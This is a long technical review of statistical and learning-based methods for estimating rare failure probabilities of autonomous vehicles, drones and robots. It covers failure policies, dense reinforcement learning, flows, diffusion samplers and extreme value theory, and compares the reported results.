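*Adaptive stress testing*, which Warner and colleagues used on their truck, also learns disturbances step by step, but it searches for the most likely failure instead of estimating p. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's ordinary probability, with a bonus for failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing rollout has the highest total reward.

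Lipkis and Agogino (2023) point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that this approach tends to give engineers many slight variations on one failure. They also note that it gives the probability density of a single exact sequence of disturbances, a tiny number easily mistaken for a very low risk.

Lipkis and Agogino at NASA instead learn a *failure policy*, which gives a dangerous disturbance for any state. They tested it on ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones, using the pilots' turns, climbs and accelerations as the disturbances. They reported that the policy brought two drones within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other in 97% of runs, which is a success rate for the search, like the truck's 94.6%.

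To estimate the probability of failure, they used the policy as a proposal distribution. At each step, the simulator draws an ordinary disturbance and, 95% of the time, shifts it by the policy's choice. They tested this on a toy problem in which crosswinds push an aircraft off the runway's centreline, and the exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10^-13. After 25,000 training rollouts and 10 million scored ones, the estimate was 3.25 × 10^-13 with a standard error of 1.38 × 10^-13. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2 million times as many rollouts for the same accuracy.

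The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because plain Monte Carlo performs very poorly at such low probabilities. On this toy problem, shifting the starting position and all the crosswinds by the right constant amounts would give an error of about 0.1% with the same number of rollouts. Lipkis and Agogino found that a half-trained policy consistently gives estimates that are too low, and that the method gets worse as runs get longer.

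### From a failure policy to a probability by MCMC

Lipkis and Agogino therefore dropped importance sampling in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025). They describe the learned policy as a bridge distribution between ordinary rollouts and failures, but their algorithm uses it only to generate the Markov chain's starting point. This still helps, because the policy starts the chain from a probable failure, and a chain that starts from an improbable one takes a long time to converge.

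They then estimate p with *path sampling*, a technique from physics. They use the same exponential tilt as neural bridge sampling, exp(−s · d(x)), where d(x) is the smallest distance to failure during a rollout and s is the strength of the tilt. Its average under P0, Z(s), falls from 1 at s = 0 towards p as s grows. The slope of ln Z(s) is minus the average distance to failure among rollouts drawn from the tilted distribution, so

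ln p = −∫ (average distance to failure at strength s) ds, with s running from 0 to infinity.

They choose many strengths at random, run a chain at each to measure the average distance, and add up the results. This gives the logarithm of p directly, so the error bars multiply or divide p by a factor and can't go below zero.

In their first test, random gusts change a drone's altitude for five seconds, and the drone fails if it drops by more than 15 m. The true failure probability p is 9.85 × 10^-12, so ln p is −25.34. After 100,000 learning episodes and 10 million chain steps, the estimate of ln p was −25.48, which makes p 13% too low. The standard error was 0.575, a factor of 1.8 in p either way, so the estimate was this close partly by luck. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of ln p were on average 0.7 standard errors too high, which at a standard error of 0.575 means overestimating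 p by about half. In a safety test, overestimating p is less harmful than underestimating it, as importance sampling tends to do.

In their second test, a drone with a realistic bug in its controller has to hover at the centre of a square. The controller should do nothing while the drone is close to the centre, but a sign error makes it also do nothing anywhere near the square's diagonals. Noise can carry the drone along a diagonal and out of the square. Ten million plain rollouts contained no failures. The learned policy found the diagonals after about 10,000 episodes, and the chain then produced many failures along them. Tests that push the drone along one axis at a time would not necessarily reveal the bug.

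### Learning only from the critical moments

Traffic is a harder setting for step-by-step methods, because a drive has thousands of steps and few of them involve any danger. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) trained the cars around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. The rest of the time, these cars drive as people do in recorded traffic.

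For every state, Feng and colleagues calculate a cautious upper estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second. If this estimate is zero, they remove the state from the training data and join the critical states on either side. In one example, a car cuts in and makes the tested car brake. A second car changes lanes 2.8 seconds later and causes a crash. Removing the 28 uncritical steps between the two manoeuvres connects the crash directly to the cut-in that led to it.

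To measure the effect, they trained eight surrounding cars to cause as many crashes as possible, once with all the data and once with only the critical states. The cars learned to raise the crash rate when 99.3% of the steps were discarded, leaving only the critical states, but not when an otherwise identical method used all the data.

For estimating p, they needed a reward that favours accurate estimates over frequent crashes. Let q_old be the traffic that generates the training data and q_new the traffic that the network is learning. The reward for a crash is

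−[P0(x)/q_new(x)] · [P0(x)/q_old(x)],

and all other rollouts get 0. Averaged over rollouts from q_old, this equals −Σ P0(x)² fail(x)/q_new(x), which is minus the term that determines the variance in importance sampling. Maximising the reward therefore minimises the variance. They kept q_old fixed throughout training. When they let the network generate its own training data instead, crashes became more frequent but the final estimate of p was too low.

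The method also limits the problem of multiplying many ratios to get a weight. While the surrounding cars drive normally, the ratio P0/q is 1 and doesn't change the weight. At 30 m/s with ten steps per second, a 25 km trip has about 8,300 steps. Feng and colleagues skipped 99.76% of the steps on such trips, which leaves about 20.

The table gives the number of simulated tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

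| Road | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

On the 400 m highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. The number of runs needed falls by a smaller factor because the crashes have uneven weights, and about 290 of them are needed to match the accuracy of 30 ordinary crashes. Feng and colleagues found that the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. Those ordinary runs included only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the overall rate well but the rate for each type only roughly.

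The table does not include the simulations used to train the traffic, but a tester can reuse it for several cars. Without retraining, the same traffic also gave accurate results about 1,000 times faster for a second driving program.

This transfer is not guaranteed. The surrounding cars learn what is dangerous for the driving models used in training, and a different car may have other weaknesses, much as a final controller may differ from its earlier versions. To address this, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) averages the predicted crash chance over several driving models and treats a state as critical if the average is above zero, meaning that at least one of the models could crash from it. A car with a weakness that none of the models share could still crash from a state marked as uncritical, but the surrounding cars would not make such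 crashes more frequent, so a short test would probably miss them.

### A real car among simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a physical car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a 4 km highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on Mcity, an urban test track at the University of Michigan. The tracks had no other traffic. A simulator followed the car's movements and fed it virtual cars that reacted to it, so collisions with them could cause no damage.

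The estimated crash rates reached the 30% target after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity. Ordinary traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, and the headline figure of a 100,000-fold acceleration comes from this comparison. The totals for ordinary traffic correspond to crash rates of a little over one in a million per test.

Unlike the simulation, the physical car has no reference value to check the estimate against, because nobody could drive it 25 million times. To reach the target with 156 tests, the traffic must have caused a virtual crash in at least a sixth of them, or about 25. With so few weighted crashes, missing a rare kind by chance could again make both the estimate and its error bar too small. The simulated 400 m highway is therefore stronger evidence for the method, since millions of runs support its estimate,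 although the acceleration there was only 2,100-fold.

The physical tests include real steering, braking and software delays, which a simulated car lacks. However, Feng and colleagues varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, which they suggest adding using large-scale driving data. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach should also help to validate medical robots and aerospace systems. Engineers in those fields would first need their own way to identify the critical moments. This is easier for cars because a crash within the next second depends mostly on positions and speeds.

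## Generative models trained to produce failures

A failure predictor rates scenarios the tester has already sampled, whereas a generative model can produce new ones. One 2025 project searched for failures inside a normalising flow and estimated their probability. Another 2025 project trained diffusion models to generate collisions, then built a planner that tries to help a simulated car avoid them.

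### Importance sampling in a flow's latent space

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) trained a flow on ordinary rollouts before the search began. Neural bridge sampling instead trains its flows during the search, and the OpenPilot testers trained theirs on failures that splitting had found. Kruse and colleagues reduced each rollout to its outcome, such as the robot's final position and heading. The flow learns an invertible map from these outcomes to a *latent space*, where they follow a standard normal distribution. The method then searches for a proposal in the latent space.

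This can make the search easier because the map shrinks regions where outcomes rarely land. Suppose half of a robot's runs end around 10 m to the left of a line and half around 10 m to the right, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. Only one run in 740 ends in the 14 m between −7 and +7. That stretch is 0.0034 units wide in the latent space, because it must hold the same small share of a standard normal distribution. If the failures lie on the inner edges of the two groups, a single bell curve can cover both edges in the latent space, whereas in the original space it would waste most of its draws in the gap between them. The map helps much less with failures on the outer edges, beyond 13 m on either side. These land at about −3.2 and +3.2 in the latent space, so the tester still needs a separate bell curve for each side.

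The search also needs a cost that shows how far a point is from failure. Kruse and colleagues map a set of known failures u1, …, um into the latent space and find the smallest ellipsoid that contains them all. This means choosing a matrix A and a vector b that minimise

log det A^-1, subject to |A·ui + b| ≤ 1 for every known failure.

The method scores a point by its distance from the ellipsoid, and a point inside counts as a failure. If the failures form several groups, each group gets its own ellipsoid, and the method uses the distance to the nearest one. The known failures can come from the training rollouts or from limits the tester sets.

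Kruse and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot that may switch turning direction mid-run, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 recovering from a dive. They used the cross-entropy method and *sequential importance sampling*, which uses MCMC to move samples towards failure in stages. The table gives the average error in p and its standard deviation over repeated trials.

| | Wheeled robot | Racing car | F-16 |
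|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per outcome | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Training rollouts | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reference rollouts | 1 million | 1.05 million | 10 million |
| Reference p | 0.0072 | 0.0062 | 0.0043 |
| Latent space, cross-entropy | +48% ± 8% | −4% ± 1% | −61.5% ± 0.1% |
| Latent space, sequential | +48% ± 12% | −4% ± 3% | −61.4% ± 0.3% |
| Original space, cross-entropy | −54% ± 27% | −1% ± 66% | −100% ± 0% |
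| Original space, sequential | +6% ± 15% | +6% ± 28% | −99.9% ± 0.3% |

The latent estimates vary much less between trials. In the original space, the cross-entropy estimate for the racing car is only 1% off on average because large errors in both directions cancel.

But the latent estimates are consistently wrong for the robot and the F-16. Two different samplers give almost the same estimates, so sampling is probably not the cause. The search checks each point against the ellipsoids without running the simulator, so it estimates how much probability the flow assigns to the ellipsoids. These also enclose safe outcomes around the failures, which raises the estimate. Kruse and colleagues consider overestimation cautious. However, the F-16 estimate is far too low. Either the flow gives the failures too little probability, or the ellipsoids miss many of them because they were built from a small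 part of the training data.

Counting failures in the training rollouts would have been more accurate. The relative error of that count is about 3.7% for the robot, 1.8% for the racing car and 1.5% for the F-16. The method could save simulations only for much rarer failures, but then the training data would contain few examples or none, and the flow would have to extrapolate the density there. A generated outcome also doesn't include the disturbances that would lead to it, so an engineer can't replay it.

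*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) addresses some of these problems. The method passes several bell curves through one shared flow and adds a penalty that keeps the resulting proposals apart, so that they don't all settle on the same group of failures. It needs no known failures, because it evaluates the system on new samples in every round and draws some of them from a broad distribution. Helal and Elvira tested it on general reliability problems rather than on robots.

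### Diffusion models that generate failures

A *diffusion model* learns to turn noise into data. Training starts from an example x0 and adds a little normal noise K times:

x_k = sqrt(1 − β_k) · x_{k−1} + sqrt(β_k) · noise.

The first factor shrinks the old values just enough that a variance of 1 stays at 1, since (1 − β_k) + β_k = 1. After the last step, almost nothing of the example remains. A neural network learns to reverse these steps, so a tester can generate a new example by starting with pure noise and applying the network K times.

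In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate disturbances that cause failures. In their method, DiFS, the network takes a safety value as an extra input, so the tester can request disturbances of a chosen severity. Training begins with disturbances from P0. In each round, the model generates disturbances closer to failure, the simulator runs them, and the model trains again on the most dangerous ones found so far. Warner's team later used DiFS on their truck.

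DiFS resembles the cross-entropy method, but its proposal distribution is much more flexible and it refits without importance weights. If one round happens to produce too many failures of one kind, the next model can learn to overproduce them too.

### Failure rate, density and coverage

Delecki and colleagues used three scores to compare the generated failures with 1,000 true failures from plain Monte Carlo. The *failure rate* is the share of generated disturbances that cause a failure in the simulator. The other two come from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Both use a ball centred on each true failure that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the true failures. *Density* is the average number of balls that a generated failure lies in, divided by k. *Coverage* is the share of balls that contain at least one generated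 failure.

A perfect generator has an expected density of 1 but an expected coverage slightly below 1. A ball contains no generated failure only if the k points nearest to its centre are all true failures. If there are as many generated points as true ones, each of the k points is a true failure with probability about one half. Expected coverage is therefore about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.97 for the k = 5 that Delecki and colleagues used.

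Results on a simulated lunar lander show why one score is not enough to evaluate a method. The lander misses its pad about 5.6 times in ten million landings, and collecting the true failures took two billion rollouts. After 100,000 rollouts, 67% of the disturbances that DiFS generated caused a miss, and its samples had a density of 0.65 and a coverage of 0.88. Adaptive stress testing had a higher failure rate, 91%, but a coverage of only 0.03, because the failures it produced were much alike. The DiFS samples fell into two groups, which seem to correspond to constant errors in the lander's measured position and tilt that make it drift.

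Density and coverage also have weaknesses. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested them and ten similar scores on simple artificial data. Density sometimes rose to around 200 for a bad generator, and none of the scores reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. They conclude that such scores can help compare generators but cannot show that a generator is good in absolute terms. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions as a remedy.

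When failures are rare, a more basic obstacle is that both scores require a large set of true failures. A tester who has collected such a set by plain Monte Carlo already has typical examples and an estimate of p.

### Collisions at an intersection

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended DiFS to varying starting positions. In the simulator, a car enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second car arrives from any direction. The tested car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets its acceleration. The disturbances are 92 numbers, which represent errors in the second car's measured position and velocity over 23 steps. Wang and colleagues chose the size of the errors to get a reasonable failure rate, so p does not describe a real sensor's errors.

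Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, trained a separate model for each direction that cars come from, because collisions with cars from the north are so common that they had dominated the training of a joint model. Generating a sample took 1,000 denoising steps, which was too slow for use while driving, so they *distilled* each model by training a faster one to imitate it in a single step. They trained the faster model on 200,000 of the original model's samples, along with a second network that learns to distinguish the two models' samples. Distillation cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds.

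Each cell below gives the failure rate, density and coverage. The true failures came from about 770 million plain rollouts, which took three weeks on a computer cluster.

| Second car from | p | Diffusion, 1,000 steps | Distilled, one step | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 × 10^-6 | 21.3% / 0.90 / 0.80 | 26.7% / 0.83 / 0.74 | 0% / – / – |
| West | 2.17 × 10^-5 | 0.94% / 0.87 / 0.43 | 1.40% / 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.69% / 0.77 / 0.24 |
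| East | 9.25 × 10^-5 | 1.60% / 0.89 / 0.78 | 1.64% / 0.94 / 0.58 | 1.38% / 0.64 / 0.38 |
| North | 7.57 × 10^-4 | 0.48% / 0.96 / 0.90 | 2.32% / 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.30% / 0.67 / 0.48 |

For cars from the south, the diffusion model makes collisions about 150,000 times as common as under P0. For cars from the north, it makes them only six times as common after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method found no collisions in the south case, but Wang and colleagues limited it to a single bell curve. Distillation preserved most of the variety in the south case but lost most of it in the north case.

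### A planner that avoids generated collisions

Wang and colleagues used the distilled models in a new planner, which is not itself trained. At each step it generates 200 error sequences, simulates them and keeps the 40 in which the cars come closest. It then chooses the accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from every position the other car reaches in those 40 runs. Near the intersection, where the models no longer work, it reuses the last batch and takes the most cautious action that the standard formula gives for any plausible position of the other car.

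The planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulated crossings, and the standard formula had 29 in the same number. That is a 62% reduction, though with so few collisions the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Both controllers failed to get across in time in about 86% of runs, the planner slightly less often.

It is unclear how much the generated collisions contributed. If the four directions are equally common, as the formula's overall collision rate suggests, cars from the north cause about 87% of its collisions. In that case the distilled model has a coverage of only 0.20, and 200 of its samples would contain about five collisions. Most of the 40 runs the planner avoids would therefore not be collisions. Wang and colleagues compared the planner only with the standard formula. Testing the same planner with ordinary random errors would have shown whether the diffusion models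 help or whether planning further ahead and driving cautiously is enough.

### From plausible failures to their probability

The south model's 21% failure rate does not indicate the value of p, which is 1.45 × 10^-6. Good density and coverage scores don't guarantee a good estimate of p either. For Kruse and colleagues' wheeled robot, the cross-entropy method in the latent space had a coverage of 0.79 and overestimated p by 48%. Sequential sampling in the original space had a coverage of 0.57, but its average error was 6%. Coverage requires only one generated failure in each ball, so a generator can score well even if it produces some kinds of failure ten times too often.

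To estimate p, a tester has to use the generator as a proposal for importance sampling, which requires its density q(x). A flow provides this density directly. A diffusion model does not, because many different noise paths can lead to the same x. The tester can instead weight the whole path:

w = P0(x0) · F(x1, …, xK | x0) / [n(xK) · R(xK−1 | xK) · … · R(x0 | x1)].

Here F is the density of reaching x1, …, xK by adding noise to x0, n is the density of the starting noise, and each R is the density of one denoising step. The average of w · fail(x0) is p, because F integrates to one over all the ways of adding noise to x0.

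With 1,000 steps, small mismatches between F and R multiply and can make the weights very uneven. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) accumulates weights and resamples during denoising, copying samples with large weights and dropping those with small ones. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (2026), on molecular simulation, warns that steering a diffusion model towards an event without such weights generally gives biased samples. Both papers use a pretrained diffusion model's distribution as the base, so a robot tester would still need to run the real simulator and use the real P0. A simpler option is to fit a flow to the generated failures, as the OpenPilot testers did after splitting, and use the flow as the proposal.

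Mixing in ordinary draws, as in the Go2 tests, gives only limited protection against failures that the generator misses. Suppose the south model misses a fifth of the collisions. A million rollouts, a tenth of them from P0, would include an average of only 0.03 collisions of the kind it misses, so the estimate would usually be a fifth too low.

### Tests on harder systems

None of the controllers in these experiments was learned. In the closest test from 2026, Warner and colleagues used DiFS on commercial truck software that chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them. This software is much harder to crash than the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula used in the intersection tests. In Warner's plain Monte Carlo runs, the Intelligent Driver Model collided 40% of the time and the commercial planner never did.

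Warner and colleagues had no true failures to compare against, so they could not compute density or coverage. They judged the nine collisions that DiFS found by their log-probabilities, which were similar to those of ordinary runs. This suggests that the sensor errors were plausible, but it can't show how many other kinds of collision the model missed. In 2026, He and colleagues tested learned policies, but their proposal does not use a flow or a diffusion model.

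## Extreme value theory: estimating a tail from ordinary rollouts

A tester can also run the controller without altering the scenarios and fit a curve to the most extreme of these ordinary rollouts. Unlike multilevel splitting, which simulates the tail, this method extrapolates it. Åsljung (2017) explains in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* that engineers who design sea walls have the same problem. They may have ten years of sea-level records and a wall that has to last a hundred, so they need to estimate levels higher than any on record. *Extreme value theory* describes the shape that most tails take far enough out. The method needs no control over the scenarios, so it also works on measurements from real robots and cars.

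### Two limit theorems

Suppose a tester divides 10,000 rollouts into 100 blocks of 100 and notes the largest value M of the behaviour measure in each block. For a wide range of distributions, these *block maxima* approach one family of curves as the blocks get larger:

P(M ≤ m) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(m − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)).

This is the *generalised extreme value distribution*, with location μ, scale s and shape ξ. When ξ is 0, the part inside the outer brackets becomes exp(−(m − μ)/s). The distribution can approximate the maximum of many samples, much as the normal distribution can approximate their average.

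Block maxima waste data, because if the two most extreme rollouts fall in the same block, only one of them counts. *Peaks over threshold* keeps every rollout above a threshold u instead, and its formula follows from the one above. Let p(m) be the chance that a single rollout exceeds m. All n rollouts in a block stay below m with probability (1 − p(m))^n, or about exp(−n · p(m)) when p(m) is small. Setting this equal to the first formula gives

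p(m) ≈ (1/n) · [1 + ξ(m − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ).

Dividing p(u + y) by p(u) gives the chance that a rollout already above u exceeds it by more than y:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = s + ξ(u − μ).

This is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. It has the same shape ξ as the distribution of block maxima, and it becomes exp(−y/σ) when ξ is 0. Multiplying it by the share of rollouts above u gives the failure probability.

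Both theorems assume independent values. Values at successive moments of one rollout are not independent, so the tester should use only the largest value from each rollout.

### What the shape means for a robot

If ξ is negative, values above u + σ/|ξ| are impossible. If ξ is 0, the tail is exponential, so each further σ divides the probability by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail falls more slowly, like a power of y, and if ξ is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite.

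Motors have limited torque and joints have end stops, so most physical measures of a robot have a largest possible value. That suggests a negative ξ, but a tester can't assume it, because the limit may lie so far beyond the data that the visible part of the tail looks exponential.

The shape also depends on how the tester expresses the measure. Suppose small distances d to an obstacle are all about equally common. Then −d has a shape of −1 and a tail that ends at zero, while 1/d has a shape of 1, although both rank the rollouts in the same order. The infinite variance of 1/d is also why standardising fails in RoCUS. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, points out that splitting depends mainly on the order of the scenarios, whereas a tail fit also depends on the values.

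### A worked example

Suppose 500 of 10,000 rollouts, or 5%, lie more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the fitted scale σ is 0.5. For a level 5 standard deviations above the mean, the excess y is 5 − 2 = 3, so y/σ is 6 and the probability of exceeding that level is 0.05 · (1 + 6ξ)^(−1/ξ).

| Shape ξ | Largest possible value | Chance of exceeding 5 | Expected number in 10,000 rollouts |
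|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 7 | 5 × 10^-6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | none | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | none | 4.5 × 10^-4 | 4.5 |

The estimate changes by a factor of almost 90 between shape parameters of −0.1 and 0.1. At −0.2 it is exactly zero, but only because the fitted curve ends at 4.5, and the robot's mechanics may allow larger values.

With k excesses, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/sqrt(k), which here is 0.045. A 95% interval around 0 therefore runs from −0.09 to 0.09, nearly the range in the table. The uncertainty in the failure probability is somewhat smaller than it appears from the table, because a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ. When the uncertainty in both parameters is included, the usual large-sample approximation gives a relative error of about 60% and an interval from 4 × 10^-5 to 4 × 10^-4. Most of this error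 comes from not knowing ξ. If the tester knew that ξ was 0, the relative error would be 27%.

Plain Monte Carlo with the same 10,000 rollouts would have a relative error of 90%, and it would need about 22,000 rollouts to match the fit. So even when the theory holds exactly, the fit only roughly halves the number of rollouts needed here. The fit is more useful further into the tail, where the rollouts contain no exceedances to count. With ξ = 0, the estimated chance of exceeding 8 is 3 × 10^-7, but the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 200 in each direction.

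### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to be low enough to leave enough rollouts for an accurate fit, but if it is too low, the theorems may not apply.

The normal distribution shows how serious the first problem can be. Its shape tends to 0 in the far tail, but very slowly. The top 5% of a standard normal variable starts at 1.64. Even with unlimited data, matching the mean and variance of the excesses over this threshold gives a shape of −0.13 and a fitted curve that ends at 5.2. The estimated chance of exceeding 4 is 1.5 × 10^-5, about half the true value, and the estimated chance of exceeding 5 is nearly 8,000 times too low. A confidence interval does not account for this error, and it narrows around the wrong value as the tester adds rollouts.

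If the tester fits only the top 0.1%, which starts at 3.09, the estimate at 5 is about a quarter too low. But only ten of 10,000 rollouts lie above that threshold, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.3.

Testers usually try several thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the fitted shape stays roughly constant. Åsljung notes that this is difficult and often relies on experience. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, automate the choice by running a goodness-of-fit test at each of 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile. Such a test can reject a bad fit to the observed excesses, but it cannot check the curve beyond them. The 5% fit to the normal distribution would probably pass with 500 excesses, because the fitted curve and the true one differ greatly only where there are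 hardly any data.

### From near misses to collisions

In road safety, testers treat near misses as the extremes and use them to estimate how often cars collide. They first need a measure of how close each near miss came to a collision. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure based on the collision itself with one based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. The second gave more robust results.

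The *brake threat number* is an example of the second type. It is the deceleration a driver needs to avoid a collision divided by the most the car can deliver. If the car ahead holds its speed, the required deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m and one closing at 2 m/s with a gap of 2 m both have a time to collision of one second, but the first has to brake at 5 m/s² and the second at only 1 m/s². If both can brake at up to 7 m/s², their brake threat numbers are 0.71 and 0.14. A tail fit to time to collision would treat these two situations as equally extreme.

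In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung tested the method on data from a field test in which people drove 250,000 km. The extrapolated frequency of rear-end collisions was reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics, but it depended on the fit. A fit to only a few of the most extreme events implied that these drivers were significantly better than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers.

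That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the check. If trained drivers may differ from the general public by an unknown amount, comparison with crash statistics can reveal only a large error in the extrapolation. The field test was also far too short to provide its own reference value. At the American injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 250,000 km of driving would lead to about 0.12 reported injuries. The study supports the narrower claim that near misses can give a collision rate of roughly the right size for human drivers in one type of crash.

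Other researchers have applied the method to automated cars. Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, estimated 2.3 to 3.7 collisions per million kilometres by extrapolating from conflicts between automated vehicles and pedestrians. Observing 100 actual collisions to check this estimate would take roughly 27 to 43 million kilometres of driving. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used the brake threat number on field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by weighing several criteria and calculated the mean time between failures with confidence intervals.

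Comparing two systems can be less demanding, since some extrapolation errors may affect both alike. In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando estimated the collision risk in steady car-following with and without ACC, which keeps the distance to the car ahead.

Estimates with some error can also be useful as an alarm. Åsljung proposes monitoring a fleet of automated cars after release and halting it if near misses suggest that the collision rate is too high. In a simulated development project, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system, compared with waiting for actual collisions.

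### When a failure is not a worse near miss

Extrapolation assumes that near misses and failures have the same causes. Many near misses involve a driver who brakes late but in time, while a crash may happen because the driver never brakes. In the OpenPilot tests, the car accelerated into the vehicle ahead because the sun had blinded its camera. Near misses caused by late braking would be almost no help in estimating how often that happens.

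Falls pose a similar problem. A walking robot can correct a small tilt by shifting its feet, but beyond some angle it can no longer recover and falls. The Go2 tests set the limit for a fall at 1.3 radians. The greatest tilt might be below 0.4 radians in nearly all rollouts and above 1.3 in the others, with almost nothing in between. A curve fitted to the tilts below 0.4 does not show how often the robot tilts too far to recover.

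The fit can also predict too many collisions, for example when an emergency brake takes over at a certain threat level and stops many situations from getting worse.

Even without a change of mechanism, scenarios may come from groups with different tails. Suppose that ordinary ground gives the tail in the example with ξ = −0.1, but one scenario in 50,000 has ice, which always pushes the measure beyond 5. The true failure probability is then about 2.5 × 10^-5, nearly five times the fitted value. There is an 82% chance that 10,000 rollouts include no ice, in which case the data contain no sign of the problem. The limit theorems still hold for the mixture, but only above a threshold that hardly any rollouts reach.

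A tester who knows about the ice can fit icy and dry scenarios separately and weight the results by how common each is. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern that most traffic studies fit one distribution to a particular site and type of conflict, and often don't account for differences between individual vehicles.

With a fast simulator, the tester can check an extrapolation by fitting a curve to 10,000 rollouts, predicting how many of the next million will exceed a given level, and then running that million to compare. A successful check at one in 100,000 makes the method more credible at one in a million, but it can't rule out a rarer mechanism.

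### Training on the worst outcomes

A tail fit can also help to train a controller. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average outcome, which may hardly change if a policy occasionally fails badly. One alternative is to minimise the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at level α is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. At α = 0.999, a batch of 10,000 rollouts has only ten that count, so the average is very noisy. A generalised Pareto fit draws on all the rollouts above a lower threshold:

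CVaR ≈ u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] · [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where r is the share of rollouts above u divided by 1 − α. (When ξ is 0, this becomes u + σ(1 + ln r).) In the worked example, r is 50, and shapes of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 give values of 3.9, 4.5 and 5.2. This is a much smaller spread than the 90-fold range for the chance of exceeding 5, so training on CVaR at this level asks less of the fit than estimating a very small failure probability.

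Davar and colleagues measured separately whether the policy improved and whether the CVaR estimate was accurate. In their first experiment, the costs followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, with a scale of (θ − 0.4)² + 2, so the policy parameter θ was best at 0.4. Each training step used 2,000 simulated costs and α = 0.998, which left four costs for the ordinary average. Over 50 runs, θ approached 0.4 faster with the tail fit than with the ordinary average for all three tail shapes they tried (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), but the CVaR estimate was significantly more accurate only for the heaviest tail, 0.8.

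They then applied the method to hedging a financial option, and simulated a million price paths for each of several policies to get reference values. With 1,000 or 10,000 paths per training step, the tail fit gave more accurate policies and CVaR estimates. Neither method settled on the best policy, because both are biased when data are limited.

This method had to repeat the simulation for every policy parameter, so it could not train a large neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this limit by differentiating the CVaR formula directly. They trained two networks to hedge an option, one using the ordinary average of the worst 0.1% of losses and the other using the tail fit. The two performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary price paths. On 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets with the largest option payoffs, the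 network trained with the tail fit had a mean loss of 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the other, and a 95th percentile of 35, compared with 49. Its advantage persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

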